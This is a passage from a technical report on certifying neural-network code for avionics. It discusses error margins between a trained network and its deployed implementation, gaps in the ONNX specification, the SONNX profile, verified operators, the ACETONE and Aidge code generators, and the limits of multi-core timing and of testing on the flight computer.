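4. They export the network to ONNX and generate code from the file.
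5. They run the trained network and the new program on the same inputs and check that no difference exceeds ε.

In symbols, with f for the true answers, f₁ for the trained network and f₂ for the program on the aircraft:

|M(f, f₁)| ≤ R − g and max |f₁ − f₂| ≤ ε ⇒ |M(f, f₂)| ≤ R

Suppose no edge of the runway box may be more than 8 pixels off, and the trained detector's worst error on the test set is 7.4 pixels. The margin is then 0.6 pixels. If the worst error were 8 pixels, the margin would be zero and the program would have to reproduce the trained network's output exactly.

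For object detectors, Valot and colleagues shift the box corners by ε in the worst direction, recompute the average precision, and find the largest ε that keeps the score acceptable. This tests errors in a box's position but not in its confidence. If rounding lowers the confidence below the threshold, the box disappears, so a team working on runway detection should compare the confidences too.

The fifth step needs no labels, so the implementation engineers can use as many new images as they like and never have to see the protected test set.

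The size of the differences depends on how much detail the model's description specifies. Valot and colleagues define four levels, each including the ones above it in the table.

| Level | What the description fixes | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical functions | The number format |
| SL1 | The number format, and what happens when a result is too large for it | The order of additions |
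| SL2 | The order of every operation, and the formulas that approximate functions such as exp | The hardware unit that does each operation |
| SL3 | The hardware units, registers and rounding rule | Nothing: the outputs are identical |

A team could aim for SL3 by working out exactly how PyTorch computes every operation and copying it. This would be very expensive, and the team would have to repeat the work for each new version of PyTorch.

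### Two helicopter case studies

Valot and colleagues tested the method on two networks for helicopters. One estimates the aircraft's weight from 20 inputs, and the other estimates the loads on it. They ran generated C code on an embedded PowerPC processor and tried other number formats on an Intel server. The table shows the largest difference from the trained network's output, over 4,288 test samples for weight and 2,000 for loads.

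| Number format | Weight estimator (margin 0.008) | Load estimator (margin 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, C code on the PowerPC | 0.0000007 | 0.0000007 |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| bfloat16 (16 bits, with fewer significant digits) | 0.02, fails | 0.01, reported as failing |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | 0.01, reported as failing |
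| 12-bit integers | 0.02, fails | 0.03, fails |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03, fails | 0.1, fails |

The 32-bit results are convincing because the differences are over 10,000 times smaller than the margins. Some of the other results are less clear. The paper reports two failures for the load estimator at a difference of 0.01, even though this is below the stated margin of 0.015.

The weight estimator's margin also seems too generous. It comes from R², a score based on squared errors. If e is the network's own error and d the difference added by the implementation, the new squared error is

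(e + d)² = e² + 2ed + d²

The paper bounds the average of the middle term using the network's average error, which has a magnitude of 0.017. Positive and negative errors partly cancel in that average. If d always had the same sign as e, nothing would cancel, and a safe bound would have to use the average magnitude of the errors, 0.053. The margin would then be only about 0.003, and the 16-bit floating-point version would be borderline instead of a clear pass.

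The researchers checked the margin only on test data. If the 4,288 samples were independent, finding no violations would give 95% confidence that fewer than 0.07% of similar inputs exceed the margin. Lowering that limit to 0.004% would take about 75,000 inputs, which is practical because they don't need labels.

The case studies also involved a lot of manual work. The engineers always had to adjust the exported ONNX file before a code generator would accept it. None of the generators they considered supported the weight estimator's recurrent layers, which carry information from one time step to the next, so the engineers rebuilt that network by hand in SCADE, a commercial design tool for safety-critical software. Neither network processes images, so a runway detector would be a much harder test.

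### Where ONNX is ambiguous

ONNX deliberately does not prescribe how a program should run a model, so two engineers can follow the specification correctly and write programs that behave differently. This freedom helps companies support many kinds of hardware, but it leaves several questions open for a certified system.

**Weights can be replaceable.** A stored value that shares a name with one of the graph's inputs is only a default. A program may let its caller override it, so one program could treat a weight as fixed while another lets outside software change it. The specification recommends listing true constants among the stored values but not among the inputs.

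The file must give the number of dimensions of the main inputs and outputs, but it can leave out the size of each dimension. A program that reserves all its memory in advance needs those sizes, so someone has to supply any that are missing.

**The order of operations is only partly fixed.** An operator must run after those that feed it, but independent branches can run in either order. The choice normally affects memory use and timing, not the result. A program may also replace an operator's standard definition with an optimised version, which can round differently.

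Valot and colleagues point out that ONNX records the number format but doesn't define overflow, which is what happens when a result is too large for that format. An 8-bit signed integer can hold values up to 127, so 127 + 1 could stay at 127 or wrap around to −128, depending on the program. In a runway detector, wrapping around could turn the strongest response in the image into the weakest. Valot and colleagues place ONNX at roughly SL0, and add that some operator definitions lack critical details even at that level.

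A file checker doesn't solve these problems. ONNX's security documentation warns that a model can pass validation and still contain operators that break the specification. Loading a file also doesn't run the full check, so the team has to run it separately.

### SONNX and the first verified operators

SONNX, short for Safe ONNX, is a working group that is writing a stricter version of ONNX for safety-critical systems. It grew out of earlier work in Toulouse. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) extended NNEF, a rival format, to describe how a network should run, and announced a group to propose an ONNX profile for aeronautics. IRT Saint Exupéry and Airbus lead the group, according to an IRT internship notice, *Proposition stage IRT* (2025). Other members include the French research agency CEA, the Portuguese company Critical Software, Thales and ONERA.

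The group plans to meet industrial safety needs without diverging from the ONNX standard, according to *W03.3 SONNX* from DATE, a 2026 electronics conference. The profile restricts which inputs and settings each operator may use. The group defines every operator in words, in mathematics and through examples, then develops a formal specification and a reference implementation from that definition.

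Two papers accepted for 2026 conferences report progress. The first, presented at SAIV, a symposium on AI verification, covers individual operators. Its software repository, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, uses Why3, a tool for writing programs and proving them correct. Each operator has an abstract definition, a concrete program, and a proof that the program always produces what the definition requires.

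For the addition of two images, the abstract definition is simply that each output value is the sum of the two input values at the same position. The concrete program stores an image as one long row of numbers, so the value in row r and column c of an image w pixels wide is at position

r × w + c

The proof has to show that the program never reads past the end of the row and always combines matching positions. Why3 then translates the verified program into C. The proof doesn't cover that translation or the C compiler, so the team still has to trust both.

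The repository's documentation does not give the number of verified operators. It includes proofs and C code for addition and sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It also mentions written specifications for convolution and matrix multiplication, among others. According to Aidge's documentation, ONNX has 193 operators. The only complete network in the repository is logistic regression, which has a single layer. A runway detector needs more operators, including ones that resize and join images.

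The second paper covers the graph that connects the operators. According to Critical Software's *Dependable AI*, the graph's abstract definition allows independent operators to run in any order, and the concrete program uses a fixed order that the researchers prove correct. The company expects the verified code to serve as a trusted reference for testing faster programs. A runway team could run the verified code and a faster program on thousands of images and investigate every difference in their outputs. This would expose many errors in the faster program but would not prove it correct.

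Other teams are working to prove properties of the C code itself. In a student project connected with this work, Sá, Liquito and Caixeiro proved that C code for two operators never reads outside its memory or overflows an integer. They had not yet proved that the numerical results were accurate.

### Code generators for embedded use

A code generator reads the network file and writes a program for the target computer. *ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) introduced a generator designed for certification. It writes separate C code for each layer, in the order the layers run, so a reviewer can match the code to the network description. The code uses fixed-size arrays and loops that run a known number of times.

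With these fixed loops, an analysis tool can calculate the program's worst-case execution time, the longest it could take to run. The tool examines the machine code, finds the slowest path through it and adds up the processor cycles. Timing a thousand runs can't replace this analysis, because the slowest case may not occur in any of them.

Aidge supports more kinds of network and more hardware. It can also compare its output, layer by layer, with that of ONNX Runtime, the standard program for running ONNX files. If the runway box is in the wrong place after conversion, the engineer can see which layer first produced a different result.

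| | ACETONE | Aidge |
|---|---|---|
| Supported networks | Fully connected and convolutional networks without feedback | 115 of 193 ONNX operators |
| Timing | Calculated worst-case limits for each layer | Measured times for each layer |
| Traceability | One piece of C code per layer | A recorded graph at each stage, and a layer-by-layer comparison |
| Number formats in published tests | 32-bit floating point | 32-bit floating point and 8-bit integers |
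| Published speed tests | A small image classifier on one and four cores | Up to seven networks on four boards, against other software |

Not every operator that Aidge supports can run on the aircraft. For operators without native code, Aidge can call ONNX Runtime, which is useful on a workstation but on the aircraft would add a large piece of software to certify. Some operators can be imported but not exported back to ONNX.

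The speed results are not directly comparable because the two projects tested different networks and boards. Aidge's *Benchmarks* compare its code with competitors such as ONNX Runtime on time, memory and energy use, but do not give worst-case limits. They also include 8-bit versions, although even 12-bit integers failed in both helicopter case studies. Classifiers often tolerate lower numerical precision because only the highest score matters, but a network that outputs runway corners may not.

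The difference between the two tools may shrink. According to the programme of a 2026 DATE workshop, *W03 Reconciling Implementation Performance and Confidence in Machine Learning*, Aidge is adopting ACETONE's approach to traceability and worst-case timing. Aidge is also an early adopter of the SONNX profile.

A third generator, emmtrix's emx-onnx-cgen, appeared in February 2026. According to *New Open-Source Release* (2026), it produces C code with a fixed memory layout that needs no operating system. In June emmtrix reported that the tool passed all of ONNX's standard operator tests. That is broader coverage than ACETONE or Aidge offers, but passing these tests does not show that the code meets a deadline.

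Licences matter here because the generated code runs on aircraft. ONERA's *ACETONE* uses the GNU Lesser General Public License. A manufacturer should check whether the licence covers the code templates that ACETONE copies into its output.

### How fast certifiable code runs

*Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) reports the best published figures for ACETONE. It extends the generator to divide a network among several processor cores. A scheduler decides before the flight which core runs each layer and when the cores exchange data. Each pair of cores communicates through reserved memory, with a flag that shows whether the data are ready.

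A network based on GoogLeNet, an image classifier with parallel branches, took 2.42 billion cycles per image on one core of a Texas Instruments board. A runway detector of this size would be far too slow. At a clock speed of one gigahertz, it would take 2.4 seconds to process each image, and in that time a landing aircraft flies about 170 metres and its camera takes 73 frames.

The paper reports that using four cores instead of one cut the total by only 8%, to 2.22 billion cycles. The layer times suggest a smaller gain, because the parallel part fell from 272 to 186 million cycles, a saving of less than 4% of the total. The first two convolutions took almost 90% of the single-core time and had no parallel branches to share among the cores. The user can split such layers by hand, but even if the whole network were divided perfectly among four cores, each image would take 0.6 seconds, the length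 of 18 frames.

The worst-case analysis also doesn't cover the processor on the test board, because the tool, OTAWA, doesn't support it. The researchers instead calculated limits for an older and simpler ARM chip and found the same 8% saving. They added a safety margin for the delays that cores cause each other rather than calculating those delays, which can be large. Loading the input took 3.3 million cycles when all four cores did it at once, compared with 1.0 million on one core.

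### Graphics processors and large networks

A graphics processor could easily run the detector at camera speed, but it is much harder to certify. It runs thousands of operations at once, often in an order that varies between runs, and its programs rely heavily on optimised libraries. *TorchLean* treats graphics-processor code as an outside component that its proofs do not cover. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues state that the aeronautics industry is still moving from single-core to multi-core processors and is not ready for dedicated accelerators. They add that certification costs usually limit safety-critical systems to four cores or fewer. Two of the boards in Aidge's benchmarks have graphics processors, but the published tests ran on a single thread of the main processor.

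Radiation is another concern at high altitude, because a particle can flip a bit in memory. In a talk summarised in the DATE programme, Fernando Fernandes dos Santos reports that compiler settings and number precision can change how often such faults make a network fail. Even if a faster version fails more often, it may produce more correct results overall because it processes more images. A team therefore cannot assume that radiation test results for one version apply to an optimised one.

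A large network may run fast enough on a board but still not fit in its memory. The smallest board in Aidge's benchmarks has 2 megabytes of permanent storage, too little for a detector with three million weights even in 8-bit form. In 32-bit form, VGG16, the largest network in the 2026 verification competition, needs 552 megabytes. The biggest LipNeXt networks, with two billion weights, would need 8 gigabytes in the same form, so the networks with the best robustness certificates are among the least likely to run on a certified computer soon.

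### Whether testing on the target is enough

Engineers in industry can argue that most of this analysis is unnecessary if they test the finished program thoroughly on the flight computer. Valot and colleagues list this as one accepted strategy, in which engineers repeat every check from the design phase on that computer and fix the implementation if any check fails. Normal avionics practice also calls for verification on the flight computer unless the applicant can justify doing it elsewhere. The current guidance on machine learning covers only levels C and D, where this argument is strongest.

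With this method, the team doesn't have to explain how PyTorch rounds or resolve every ambiguity in ONNX, because the tests cover the combined effect of export, optimisation and compilation. The computing time is also manageable. Replaying 30,000 recorded approaches of 82 seconds each would take about a month on one flight computer that processes images as fast as the camera records them, or three days on ten. Collecting the approaches would take much longer.

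But the overall score can stay the same even when individual results change, for example if the new program misses 20 runways that the original found and finds 20 that the original missed. Some faults may also appear only with inputs missing from the test set, such as an overflow in very bright images. Valot and colleagues warn that EASA's objective for this stage limits verification to the test set, which may not be sufficient or appropriate for checking an implementation. The team would also have to repeat the tests after changing the compiler or processor.

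At level D, thorough testing on the target should be enough. At level C, the team should also compare the program's raw outputs with the trained network's on each image, including new images without labels. This comparison takes little extra work and would reveal the 40 runways that changed. A team that relies on a formal proof needs more than these tests, because the proof applies to the aircraft's program only if the team can bound the difference between the program's outputs and the network's for every image the proof covers.
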